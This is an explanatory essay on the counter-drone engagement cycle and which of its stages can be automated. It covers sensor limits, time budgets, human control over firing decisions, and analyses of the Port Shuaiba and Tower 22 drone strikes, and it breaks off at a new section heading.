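# Detect, identify, decide, defeat: the counter-drone engagement cycle and which of its stages can be automated

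## The four stages and the time they share

Counter-drone defence protects a place, a ship or troops against uncrewed aircraft. These range from shop-bought quadcopters that carry a grenade to winged attack drones that fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on arrival. The defender must detect the drone, identify it, decide what to do about it, and defeat it before it is too late. This sequence is called the engagement cycle. Machines can do some or all of the work in each stage, and armed forces now have to choose how much of it to automate. That depends on what each stage requires and how many seconds remain for it.

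### One engagement, from echo to wreckage

An air base might have a search radar, a camera on a motorised mount and a launcher for small interceptor missiles. The radar receives a faint echo from six kilometres away. A single echo may be a bird or rain, so the software waits for more and joins them into a track, a moving object that the system follows over time and shows to the operators as one symbol. The software then points the camera at the track, and the screen shows a delta-winged aircraft with a propeller at its tail. The base sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. It gets no answer, but this doesn't prove the aircraft is an enemy, because a friendly one with a broken transponder wouldn't answer either. The operator then labels the track hostile because no friendly flight is listed for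 that route and hour, friendly forces fly no aircraft of this shape, and it is heading for the fuel store.

An officer with the authority to fire must now decide whether to engage and with what. The drone is still out of range of the base's guns, and jamming its radio link would achieve little if it is steering itself, so the officer orders a missile. While the missile is in flight, the radar crew keeps tracking the drone in case of a miss. The missile hits, and the wreck falls in a field outside the fence. Soldiers examine it through optics from a safe distance. If they suspect explosives, they mark the spot with tape or a bright panel that a disposal team can see from 50 to 100 metres away. Once the wreck is safe, the parts go up the chain of command to people who work out how to counter future drones.

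The base is imaginary, but the order of events follows the U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for units of brigade size and below.

### The question each stage answers

Detecting a drone means establishing that something is there. Henderson (2020), in *Detection and Classification of Small UAS for Threat Neutralization*, describes this as telling an object apart from its background, without yet knowing what the object is. The detection stage passes on a track rather than a single position report. The U.S. Army manual defines a location as where a threat is at one moment, and a track as a compilation of location reports over time.

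Identifying the drone means establishing whose it is. This stage labels the track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. "Unknown" is a valid label, and often the only one the evidence supports.

The decide stage produces an order, which may be to hold fire. The Army divides this stage into two decisions, first whether it needs to engage and then how. In the defeat stage, the defenders carry out the order with an effector, which is anything used to stop the drone, such as a jammer, a gun, an interceptor drone or a laser. If they miss, they return to the decide stage with less time than before.

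Identifying a drone and deciding whether to engage it are separate steps. Army commanders make part of the decision in advance by issuing a standing instruction called a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", troops may engage any drone that they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may engage only drones that they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they fire only in self-defence or on orders from a proper higher authority. If the status changes from "free" to "tight", troops may no longer engage an unknown drone, even though they know just as much about it as before.

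### What it is and whose it is

Identification is easy to confuse with classification. Classifying a track means determining what kind of object it is, such as a bird, a quadcopter or a fixed-wing drone, while identifying it means determining whose it is. *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Watling and Bronk, 2024), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, separates the two tasks and calls the sorting of friendly from hostile drones "discrimination". The Army's manual separates them less clearly. It defines identification as determining the friendly or hostile character of a contact, but two paragraphs later it says identification should produce a category or an exact make and model.

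Even if a camera identifies a drone's make and model perfectly, operators may still not know whether to shoot it down. The Army's table of drone types lists the DJI Mavic, a small Chinese quadcopter on general sale, as an example of a threat. But *The Pentagon says drones are not a ‘silver bullet’* (Slayton, 2026) opens with a photograph of an American infantryman flying a Mavic on exercise in Latvia in April 2026.

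Classification and identification also use different evidence. Henderson classifies drones by shape, size and the flicker that turning rotors add to a radar echo. The Army distinguishes two methods of identification. Positive identification uses observed characteristics of the target, including its appearance and its response to an IFF signal. Procedural identification depends on whether the aircraft keeps to the places, heights, headings and times that the airspace plan assigns to friendly aircraft. The Army prefers positive identification but expects units to combine the methods, and with drones they often have little choice, because many friendly drones carry no IFF equipment. Class is still useful evidence of ownership where only one side flies a type, as in the example above, but not once the other side captures, buys or copies that type.

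### Other ways to cut the sequence

Armed forces divide the engagement cycle into stages differently. US Army tank crews learn a five-step direct-fire process: detect, identify, decide, engage, assess. *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery* requires the tank commander to positively identify the threat before giving the command to fire, to guard against firing on friendly forces.

Air forces more often use the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Defensive Counter-Air Operations* (Schmidt and Pronk, 2021), a chapter for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, applies this sequence to drones. "Find" begins with intelligence work long before any launch. "Fix" means identify. "Target" includes a last check that the class and identity are right, coordination, and final approval under the law and the rules of engagement. After the shot, "assess" leads to an all-clear, another attempt or a warning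 to the sites under threat.

The shortest version of the cycle comes from Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to coordinate drone defence across the services. According to Unmanned Airspace's *US task force publishes counter-UAS tactical reference guide*, the task force's 2026 pocket guide covers drones up to Group 3, a US military class with an upper limit of 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). Task & Purpose's *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide from drones* lists the guide's four steps: detect the drone, track it and identify it as hostile or friendly, defeat it, and report it.

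| Sequence | Detect | Identify | Decide | Defeat | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army counter-drone manual | detect, warn, track | identify | decide | defeat | exploit the wreckage |
| Army direct fire | detect | identify | decide | engage | assess |
| Air defence | find | fix, track | target | engage | assess |
| JIATF 401 pocket guide | detect | track and identify | no separate step | defeat | report |

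In the pocket guide's sequence, a soldier who has labelled a drone hostile goes straight on to defeating it. But the drone may be over a crowded barracks, where its falling wreck would do more harm than its filming. A jammer may cut off the defenders' own radios, or the soldier may have no authority to fire. The sequence also leaves out the seconds a decision takes and the name of the person responsible for it. If a crew identifies a drone correctly but nobody has permission to shoot, an investigator using the guide's steps would have to record a failure to identify or a failure to defeat, though neither happened. The omission is worse for automation, because if an automatic identifier is connected to an automatic gun, the machine also makes the decision, even though nobody chose to give it that power.

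The pocket guide is a memory aid, and the task force warns that it is no substitute for doctrine. JIATF 401 covers decisions at greater length in its longer handbook, *Small Drones, Big Problems*, released in July 2026. An Inside Unmanned Systems article, also titled *Small Drones, Big Problems*, describes the handbook's "Five Ds": detect, deny, disrupt, defeat and discipline. Denial means hiding or moving the drone's target, and disruption means making the drone's flight difficult, mainly by interfering with its control link or navigation. Discipline covers clear rules of engagement and authority to act, and rehearsed procedures for when identification is incomplete or a network degrades. Slayton reports that, in the handbook, the task force argues that defenders have already made or missed the most important decisions by the time a drone is overhead. JIATF 401's *Joint Interagency Task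 Force 401 publishes counter-drone handbook* (2026) also stresses training that gives troops the permissions to respond in real time.

So the task force makes much of the decision in advance, which saves seconds when time is short. But whoever writes a rule has not seen the drone that someone will later apply it to.

### The time budget

The time budget is the number of seconds between first detection and the last moment at which the defenders can still stop the drone. For a drone flying straight in at constant speed it is

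t = (R_detect − R_stop) / v

where R_detect is the distance at which the sensors first pick up the drone, R_stop the distance by which the defenders must have stopped it, and v its speed. R_stop is rarely zero. Wreckage keeps moving forward after a hit, and a drone that drops bombs has to go down before it reaches its release point. The air base above detects at 6 km and, let us say, has to stop the drone by 1 km, which leaves 5 km of usable distance. At 50 metres per second the budget is 100 seconds. At 125 metres per second it is 40.

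Those speeds represent a propeller-driven attack drone and a jet-powered one. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the JIATF 401 handbook places the Iranian Shahed-136 in a class of medium drones that fly at 70 to 140 miles per hour, or 31 to 63 metres per second, so 50 metres per second is an ordinary speed for it. The figure of 125 metres per second has weaker support. It equals 243 knots, just under the 250-knot ceiling in the U.S. Army table for drones of Groups 2 and 3. That ceiling applies to whole weight classes and is not a measurement of any jet-powered model, so 125 metres per second is best taken as a plausible fast case.

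Suppose now that the defeat stage needs 20 seconds to aim, launch and reach the target.

| | 50 m/s | 125 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget over 5 km | 100 s | 40 s |
| Left for identifying and deciding, after 20 s for defeat | 80 s | 20 s |
| Left if the defenders also keep 20 s for a second attempt | 60 s | 0 s |

The faster drone flies two and a half times as fast as the slower one but leaves only a quarter of the time for identifying and deciding, because the missile takes 20 seconds whatever the target's speed. (The fixed 20 seconds is a simplification, since an interceptor's flight time depends on where it meets the drone.) A defender who wants a second shot at the faster drone has no time left to identify it and decide. Extra detection range also helps less, since each additional kilometre adds 20 seconds against the slower drone but only 8 against the faster.

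Small drones fly more slowly, but radar also detects them later. Henderson gives radar ranges of 1 to 3 km for them and says defenders have 40 seconds before a small drone 1 km away takes effect. That implies a speed of 25 metres per second and an R_stop of zero. If the defenders had to stop the drone 200 metres away, they would have 32 seconds. The handbook gives a lower speed for small drones, 20 to 45 miles per hour. At 45 miles per hour, defenders have 75 seconds if radar detects a quadcopter at 2 km and they must stop it by 500 metres. That is close to the time they have against a much larger drone at much greater range.

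The formula counts from the first detection, even if nobody is watching the screen. Some of the available time is spent waiting for enough echoes to make a firm track, and more is spent relaying reports. In the Army's manual, a soldier who spots a drone reports it on the platoon's radio net, and others relay the warning to company, battalion and brigade. If each of the four nets took five seconds, this would use up all 20 seconds that the faster drone leaves. A commander can avoid the wait by giving lower units the authority to fire, which the Army says speeds up the response but raises the risk of destroying a friendly drone. If several drones come at once, the defenders have to deal with all of them in the same time, and if no sensor detects a drone, they have no time to respond.

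In some cases the main constraint is information rather than time. In December 2023 unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. The Air Force moved its F-22 fighters elsewhere before officials could establish what was flying, who was flying it and why. Without that information, a faster computer at the decision stage would not have helped them.

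### People and machines in the cycle

Three terms describe how much control a person has over the use of force. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves that engagement, so the drone gets through if the person hesitates too long.

With a human on the loop, the system can fire by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. If the supervisor hesitates too long, the system fires, even if the target is a friendly aircraft.

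When the human is out of the loop, the system selects and engages targets without anyone approving or supervising. People influence the outcome only beforehand, by limiting where, when and at what the system may shoot.

Task saturation occurs when an operator has more to attend to than time allows and so drops some tasks. It can happen without a large attack. According to Watling and Bronk, when a crew sets a traditional air-defence radar to show small, slow targets, the display fills with false returns and the crew's workload rises steeply before any drone has arrived.

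Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Time pressure plausibly makes it worse, because checking the output takes seconds longer than accepting it.

Automation that relieves saturation can also encourage automation bias. Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-UAS* (2026) approves of the JIATF 401 handbook for treating artificial intelligence as a way to reduce cognitive overload while leaving judgement to people. Software that removes returns it classifies as false does reduce the load, but it also takes away the operator's chance to notice that one of them was real. An operator who has watched the filter work well for months has little reason to check what it removed.

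Designers can automate each stage separately. Software can form tracks and point a camera while people do everything else, or a computer can steer a missile that a person has chosen to launch. Henderson insists that no human should stand between the radar and the camera, because the handover has to be immediate. He also favours automatic classification of the images. Under both proposals, people can still control the decision to fire. In the handbook, JIATF 401 makes a similar distinction, using automation to mean routine work such as following objects and cueing sensors. Autonomy depends on context and is constrained by rules of engagement, civilian risk and legal accountability, with more latitude in combat than in homeland protection. The task force wants artificial intelligence to sort data and flag anomalies, but not to decide what to engage.

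Human approval is a weaker safeguard when machines do the work before it. The officer "in the loop" approves the shot, but may be relying on a track that software formed, a class that software assigned and a label that an operator took from the software's suggestion. In the example, the officer and operator have at most 80 seconds to question any of that for the slower drone and at most 20 seconds for the faster one.

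## Port Shuaiba, 2026: a drone that no sensor detected

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit a US Army command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbour in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding 35. According to the Army's inquiry, no radar or other defensive measure had detected the drone. The time budget starts at the first detection, so in this case it never started.

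### The morning of 1 March

The dead belonged to the 103rd Sustainment Command, an Army Reserve logistics unit from Iowa. Before the war, commanders had moved its operations centre out of Camp Arifjan, a large base more than ten miles to the south, to spread troops out in case Iran attacked. Survivors interviewed for CBS News' *Army survivors of deadly attack in Kuwait dispute Pentagon's account* described the new command post as a wood and tin workspace about as wide as three trailers. The concrete walls around it could stop mortar and rocket fragments but gave no cover from above.

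The Associated Press obtained the Army's report on 2 December 2026, and its article in The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), gives the timeline. Soldiers took shelter in bunkers at 7 am. At about 9.38 an all-clear came over the port's loudspeaker, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. Just before 10 the drone came through the roof. *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, an ABC News account of the report carried by KJLH, adds that the 7 am alarm was the third since 10 pm, and that soldiers heard a "unique sound" for about ten seconds before the impact. The survivors who spoke to CBS News put the all-clear earlier, at around 9.15, and the strike about half an hour later.

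The all-clear may have been correct when it came. The port lies about 104 km from Iran, and investigators concluded that the drone was a Shahed with a jet engine. LB.ua (2025) gives an expected top speed of 550 to 600 km/h for the Geran-3, Russia's version of the jet-powered Shahed. That is about 160 metres per second, compared with 125 in the fast case for the imaginary air base. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) explains that jet-powered Shaheds slow down on long flights to save fuel, but 104 km is a short flight, and at full speed it would have taken the drone 11 minutes. The launch point isn't public. If the crew launched the drone from near the Iranian coast, it took off after the all-clear. If they launched it from 200 km away or more, it was probably already in the air. Whoever gave the all-clear saw no track on the display, but that could mean either that the sky was empty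 or that the sensors had missed something.

### What the Army and the survivors dispute

The Army's report states that "every effort was made" to prevent deaths, and that all US bases and installations in Kuwait had "layered defence capabilities" against ballistic missiles and drones. Soldiers at the port gave Army investigators a different account, and one knew of gate guards and an unarmoured truck but no air defence. The Associated Press had earlier reported that the only US air-defence cover came from a Patriot missile battery near Camp Arifjan, which was poorly suited to shooting down Iranian drones.

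Both statements could be true, since a country's layered defences may not reach a particular harbour. It is harder to reconcile the accounts of what defences the port itself had. The Washington Post's sources, relayed in UNN's *US did not detect the Iranian "Shahed" drone that killed service members*, said the inquiry had found several counter-drone systems in place there. But soldiers said in sworn statements, collected in WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*, that they had watched quadcopters hover over the port the night before the strike and had no means of shooting them down. Several described trying to obtain a counter-drone system in the days before the strike, and one said the Army had replied that it was "not a priority" for the site. Another said the Army had refused overhead cover for the operations centre because a different location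 needed the materials more.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth denies that this happened. In a letter to US Central Command, Senator Tammy Baldwin quotes him as telling her at a July hearing that "there was not a single drone or defense request denied at any level" (Baldwin, 2026). That might be consistent with a request going unanswered, but the soldiers say they were refused and given reasons. The two sides also disagree about the risk. According to the report, planners chose the port partly because intelligence suggested it was an unlikely target, but survivors told CBS News they had seen intelligence that put it on an Iranian target list.

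The survivors' account of what equipment the port had is better supported. Many of them gave it separately and under oath, and press descriptions of the Army's report name no counter-drone system at the site. The inquiry also had a limited purpose, which an official told the Associated Press was to establish facts rather than wrongdoing (The Times of Israel, *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*). Members of Congress have questioned the inquiry's independence because the parent command of the unit that was hit ran it.

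Less is known about why detection failed. The Post's sources said the drone had dived vertically onto the building, and Fakti.bg's *US Air Defenses Failed to Detect Iranian Drone* relays that the reasons are in a separate classified report. According to Anews, military briefers told the families that the drone used "new, advanced technology" that was "undetectable" at the time. A jet engine alone would not make a drone undetectable. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new drone outruns old Shahed by four times*, a Ukrainian air-defence colonel says the jet-powered Geran-3 is easier to detect on radar than the propeller version. The Iranian drone may have differed from the Russian one, or there may have been no suitable sensor covering the port.

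### What each kind of sensor misses

A radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a drone that reflects one sixteenth as much as an aircraft disappears at half the range. The curvature of the Earth sets another limit, however strong the echo. The greatest distance at which a radar can have a clear line to a target is approximately

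d ≈ 4.12 × (√h_antenna + √h_target)

with d in kilometres and both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the air bending radio waves slightly downwards, which carries them a little past the visible horizon. Take an antenna on a 9-metre mast and a drone flying at 25 metres. The square roots are 3 and 5, so the radar horizon is 4.12 × 8, or 33 km. At 160 metres per second the drone covers that distance in just under three and a half minutes. Hills, buildings and storage tanks usually shorten it further. Raising the antenna helps a great deal: from a balloon at 900 metres, the horizon for the same drone is 144 km. The EurAsian Times reports that NATO has looked at balloons and blimps for this purpose.

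The horizon explains many missed drones, but it probably doesn't explain this one alone. A drone needs height before it can dive. At 1,000 metres, it would be above the horizon of the 9-metre mast from 143 km away, farther than the Iranian border. Even if it flew low and climbed only at the end, the Earth's curvature would hide only the lowest metre of air above the port from a radar at Camp Arifjan, 16 km away.

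A vertical dive causes a different problem, because many radars suppress ground echoes by discarding anything that is not moving towards or away from the antenna fast enough. A drone that starts a vertical dive at 1,000 metres, 16 km from the radar, moves almost entirely across the beam. Only about 10 of its 160 metres per second are towards the radar, no more than a bird or a car might show. A radar at the port itself might miss the drone because many search radars do not cover the cone of sky directly overhead. Either effect could have contributed at Port Shuaiba, but no public information confirms it.

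Radio-frequency sensors passively pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. The Chuyka 3.0, a portable Ukrainian detector described by UNITED24 Media, intercepts analogue video from up to 4 km away and shows soldiers what the enemy pilot is watching. These sensors cannot detect a drone that sends no radio signal, such as one that trails a fibre-optic cable or steers itself to stored coordinates. At Port Shuaiba, they might well have picked up the quadcopters of the night before and missed the Shahed the next morning.

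Cameras can provide images detailed enough to classify a drone, but a camera that can show one several kilometres away has a narrow field of view. A camera with a view two degrees wide would need 180 positions to cover the horizon once at a single elevation. So cameras mostly confirm what another sensor has found. Darkness, cloud and dust also limit them, although a thermal camera can detect a hot jet exhaust at night.

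Acoustic sensors are microphones with software that recognises engine noise. They need no line of sight and can detect drones that transmit no radio signals. Their range is a few kilometres at best, and wind, rain and city noise reduce it.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

Making any of these sensors more sensitive also produces more false alarms. A radar receiver always contains some random noise, and its software reports an echo only when the signal exceeds a threshold. In the simplest textbook model, the chance that noise alone exceeds a threshold of T times its average power is e^(−T). If the radar divides the sky into a million cells and checks each of them on every sweep, lowering T from 13.8 to 11.5 increases the number of false echoes from about one per sweep to about ten.

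Because of the fourth-power law, that lower threshold adds less than 5 per cent to the range. The imaginary air base would detect its drone at 6.3 km instead of 6 km. It would gain less than six seconds against the slower type and get ten times as many false echoes.

The software can still use a low threshold because it waits for several echoes before it forms a track, and noise rarely produces an echo in a consistent place three times in a row. If the antenna turns once every four seconds and the software requires three echoes, the track appears eight seconds after the first echo. That delay matters little when a drone is 30 km away, but a drone that first becomes detectable at the top of a 1,000-metre dive hits the ground in about six seconds, before the third echo.

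False alarms also do harm on the ground. Each alarm at Port Shuaiba stopped work at a headquarters that was moving munitions around the Middle East, and the soldiers had already spent much of the night going in and out of bunkers. Firing on weak tracks can do far more harm, because friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace. A day after the strike, friendly fire brought down F-15s over Kuwait.

### Ukraine's microphones

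Ukraine faced the problem of low-flying Shaheds years earlier and put microphones on radio towers and telephone poles. In the largest network, Sky Fortress, each unit has a microphone in a small parabolic dish. Software trained on recordings separates drone engines from traffic, wind and farm machinery. When several units pick up the same engine at slightly different times, a central computer uses the differences to calculate the drone's position and heading, which it sends to the tablets of mobile gun crews.

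In July 2024, Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* reported almost 10,000 sensors. Kaszeta (2026), in *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system*, gives 14,000 to 15,000 but cautions that this figure is alleged. At a reported price of $400 to $1,000 each, 14,000 sensors would cost $5.6 million to $14 million.

There is much less evidence of how well the network performs. The most often repeated figure is that Ukrainian forces using it once shot down 80 of 84 drones. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NATO's assistance and training mission for Ukraine, includes this figure but lists only press articles and websites as its sources, and a disclaimer states that its writers used AI services for research, drafting or editing. It also puts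 the network at about 14,000 sensors and then recommends expanding it to around 12,500, presumably because the two numbers come from articles of different dates. Even if the 80 of 84 figure is right, it doesn't show how many of those drones the microphones detected first, or how many false alarms the crews responded to. An American general has praised the network in public, but that doesn't measure its performance either.

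Lithuania may provide an outside test of the system. It announced in October 2026 that it was deploying a pilot version, and tv3.lt's *Ministerija* reports that the trial will assess how well the system detects and recognises low-flying drones there.

Russia has already adapted by starting to fly Shaheds above 2,000 metres, Janes reports. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's FENEK acoustic system now detects cruise missiles* reports that the maker of FENEK, a different Ukrainian system, claims a range of 3 km against Shaheds. If a microphone has that range in every direction, it can detect a drone at 2,000 metres over little more than half the ground area it covers for a low-flying one.

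Jet engines are a bigger difficulty, because sound takes time to arrive. For a drone that flies straight at the microphone, the warning is

t = d / v − d / c

where d is the distance at which the microphone can first pick up the engine, v the drone's speed and c the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. At 4 km, a propeller-driven Shahed flying at 50 metres per second gives 68 seconds of warning. A jet-powered one at 160 metres per second gives 13. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská obrana drony také poslouchá. Zvook hledá jejich zvukovou stopu pomocí mikrofonů* makes the same point about cruise missiles, which are almost overhead by the time their sound reaches the ground.

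The ten seconds of strange noise at Port Shuaiba fit this arithmetic. If the drone was approaching at 160 metres per second, it was about 3 km away when it made the first sound the soldiers heard. Microphones at the port would have given little more warning than the soldiers' ears did. Ukraine gets its longer warnings from sensors spread along the whole route, but a drone flying directly from Iran to Port Shuaiba crosses the Persian Gulf, where there are no telephone poles to mount sensors on.

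### Why faster decisions would not have helped

Detection is already the most automated stage of the engagement cycle, since nobody has to approve each radar echo. No published account of Port Shuaiba describes an operator who overlooked a track or an officer who hesitated over one. Because no sensor detected the drone, a faster identification system or an automatic gun would have had no track to act on. The Ukrainian interceptor drones that Pentagon leaders reportedly declined to deploy at bases in the Middle East would also have needed a track.

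The drone's flight was long enough to allow a defence. A radar that picked it up at 33 km would have left more than three minutes, enough to get people back into the bunkers even if nobody could shoot. But the defenders had no information about the drone's approach.

Automating the all-clear would not have changed the outcome either. A program that gave the all-clear after the track list had been empty for long enough could have sent the soldiers back to the same building. To avoid this, it would need data on which parts of the sky its sensors covered, and it would have to withhold the all-clear when coverage was poor. A careful officer would need the same information, and no public account shows whether anyone had it that morning.

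The alarm is a better candidate for automation. With 13 seconds of warning, two radio relays of five seconds each would leave people three seconds to react. A microphone wired directly to a siren would leave them nearly all 13, which is too little to reach a bunker across a yard but enough to drop to the floor and put on a helmet. A false alarm would interrupt work but wouldn't shoot anyone down, so the siren can be set to a sensitivity that would be reckless for a gun. That sensitivity is limited by how many false alarms people will tolerate before they stop reacting.

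The most important decisions at Port Shuaiba, made days before the drone arrived, were where to put the headquarters, what to put on its roof, and which sensors to send there.

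## Tower 22, 2024: a track on the screen that nobody assessed

No sensor detected the drone at Port Shuaiba. Two years earlier, a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. Army investigators concluded that it had appeared on the defenders' radar screen about four minutes before it struck. The outpost housed about 350 troops near the point where Jordan, Syria and Iraq meet, and supported al-Tanf, a US garrison 12 or 13 miles away in Syria. Iran-backed militias had been attacking American positions in Iraq and Syria since October 2023 but had largely spared Tower 22.

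### From the warning to the explosion

The most detailed press account comes from The Washington Post (2025), which obtained the Army's investigation through a freedom of information request. The investigation is more than 4,500 pages long, but the Army withheld over half of them and blacked out much of the rest.

The troops had reasons to worry before the strike. In October a drone came down outside the perimeter, and in the following weeks soldiers saw small reconnaissance drones they struggled to detect or disable. On 20 January 2024 three attack drones targeted al-Tanf, according to The Intercept's *American Base in Jordan Where Drone Killed 3 U.S. Troops* (2024). The night before the strike, someone pointed a laser at Tower 22 from a camp for displaced Syrians less than two miles away.

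Just after 4 am on 28 January, the base received an intelligence report that a Telegram channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack. The second-in-command told the watch team in the base defence operations centre to "stay vigilant".

At 5.30 the team watched an American drone finish a surveillance flight. At 5.31 the screen pinged and showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team and the base's surveillance camera were still following the American drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the new object as a threat or told the base to take cover. At 5.35 there was a low whirring sound, like a lawn mower, and the attack drone exploded in the living quarters.

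A leader burst into the operations centre and screamed at the crew, asking how they had not seen the drone. The call to take cover went out only after that. *The Hometown Heroes of Tower 22* (Sheely, 2024) gives survivors' accounts from the sleeping quarters. The deputy base commander woke to a low rumble a split second before the impact. A radar operator who had been asleep about 15 metres from the explosion ran to a bunker, then left about 45 seconds later for the operations centre to help look for a second drone. Another drone approached later, and the defences at al-Tanf shot it down.

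Counts of the wounded differ. The Pentagon first reported more than 40, and the Justice Department used the same figure when it described the charges against two men over the drone's navigation system. But by 31 January the National Guard (2024) had counted at least 41 injured among its own members alone, with 14 still under evaluation. The Post's figure a year later, more than 70, is probably closer to the truth, because doctors can take days or weeks to diagnose a brain injury from a blast.

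### What the radar showed

American officials have given three explanations for why the defenders did not respond. The day after the attack, they said that the defenders had mistaken the drone for the returning American one and let it pass. TRT World's *Drone misidentification may have killed US troops at Jordan base* and The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* both reported this explanation. About a week later, the military's initial assessment contradicted it. According to The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, the military now thought the drone had probably flown too low to be detected.

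The full investigation blamed the operations centre for its "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft" on the radar. The crew disputed this, telling investigators they had not seen the drone on their screens. They described two objects they had taken for birds or judged too far away to be a concern.

A low flight path is a weak explanation for a radar missing the drone completely. One official called the drone a Shahed-101, which is propeller-driven. At 50 metres per second, the speed of the slower drone in the air base example, it would have been 12 km away at 5.31. By the horizon formula, a radar on a 9-metre mast has a clear line of sight over flat ground to anything 12 km away, whatever its height. Flying low could therefore have delayed detection until the last few minutes, which would fit the investigators' timeline. It is unlikely to have prevented detection altogether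 on open ground, though a fold in the terrain or a faulty radar could have done so.

The investigators and the crew may also have been describing the same echo. If one of the two dismissed objects was the drone, somebody looked at it and misjudged it. If the drone was a third object, it was on the display for four minutes without anyone noticing it. The published findings fit either account, and which one is true affects what automation would have helped.

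### Where each stage stopped

| Stage | Between 5.31 and 5.35 | What the crew lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A radar showed an unknown object | Attention to the new track |
| Identify | The object stayed unknown, or the crew took it for a bird or a distant object | A camera image of it |
| Decide | Nobody ordered an alarm or a response | Clear authority and a practised drill |
| Defeat | No reported attempt | A weapon that could shoot a drone down |

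The cycle failed at identification, with most of the available time left. If the crew had taken 15 seconds to turn the camera, 30 to study the picture and 15 to sound the alarm, people would still have had three minutes to wake up and reach a bunker.

Stopping the drone would have been much harder. According to the investigation, the base's only counter-drone defences were electronic warfare systems, which interfere with a drone's electronics, control link or navigation. The Associated Press had reported that Tower 22 also had Coyotes, which are small turbine-powered interceptors, but The Intercept found that the Army had not confirmed this. If the drone was steering itself, the crew could still have jammed its satellite navigation, but that might also have disturbed the American drone that was landing. The crew's best response was a warning, which didn't require knowing whose drone it was.

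### The investigators' causes

The Army put much of the blame on the watch crew and its leaders. Crew members were confused about who was responsible for what. An enlisted leader ran the night shift, although the Army regarded night as the most likely time for an attack. Without an officer, the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The base's drills were inadequate, and the night crew worked 12-hour shifts and suffered from "cumulative exhaustion". The radars also did not classify what they detected, so the crew had to work out whether an object was a bird or a drone.

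Commanders above the base had made the crew's job harder. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the headquarters for Army operations in the Middle East, refused the base an air-defence system that could shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. The base also asked for a radar that was better at detecting drones but did not get one. The Washington Post points out that investigators criticised Tower 22's leaders for failing to "visualize risk" even though their superiors had also underestimated it.

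Troops who had served at Tower 22 gave The Intercept an even worse account of the equipment. An airman said the TPS-75, a mobile radar of 1960s design, had been broken 80 per cent of the time he was there. He left before the attack, so his account is little evidence of the radar's condition that morning. A soldier said outposts in the region relied on warnings by secure phone, which people sometimes passed on by knocking on doors. Tower 22 did have a loudspeaker, which staff used after the explosion to call for blood donors. If it could be heard across the whole base, the crew already had a way to wake everyone.

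The refused equipment and the crew's mistakes mattered at different stages. An anti-drone weapon would have helped only after somebody decided to use it. A better radar might have given an earlier or clearer track, but the crew would still have had to look at it and feel free to act. The Army's remedies dealt mostly with people. It cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and increased training. The family of one of the dead soldiers learned that four officers had faced disciplinary action.

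Some of these weaknesses are not unique to Tower 22. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American air-power think tank, argues in a slide presentation that air bases have concentrated on ground threats and that their base defence operations centres were never designed for air threats. It adds that taking shelter is the only response to an air attack that airmen train for. At Tower 22, taking shelter required no new weapon, but somebody had to give the order.

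### Watching one drone and missing another

The crew told investigators that watching the friendly drone land may have distracted them. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people concentrating on one thing fail to notice another in plain view. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes between basketball players in a video. About half of them did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

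Experts make the same mistake. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search for nodules. Twenty missed the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it. An operator can therefore look straight at an object on the screen without noticing it.

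Neither experiment matches Tower 22 exactly, because nobody had warned the participants about gorillas, but the crew had just received a warning about drones. A closer parallel is satisfaction of search, in which radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss a second. A drone arrived at about 5.30, when the watch team expected one.

Long shifts make such misses more likely. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for occasional double-length jumps, and within about half an hour they began to miss more of them. A night shift at Tower 22 lasted 12 hours.

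This was task saturation, even though only a few objects were on the screen. Task saturation depends less on the number of symbols than on whether the jobs compete for the same eyes, camera and decision-maker. Following a landing and studying an unknown track both take continuous attention. Air forces have long known this problem in cockpits as channelised attention. Air Combat Command reports that an investigation board attributed the loss of an MQ-9A drone partly to "channelized attention" after its crew tried to abort a landing with the engine shut down.

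Saturation explains the first minute better than it explains the other three. Once the friendly drone was down, the crew had time to return to the unknown object, but nothing required them to. The ping had sounded, and dropping the task had no visible consequence until the explosion. Investigators considered it possible that the militants had timed the strike for a landing because the base's view of incoming threats was limited then.

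### A camera that turns by itself

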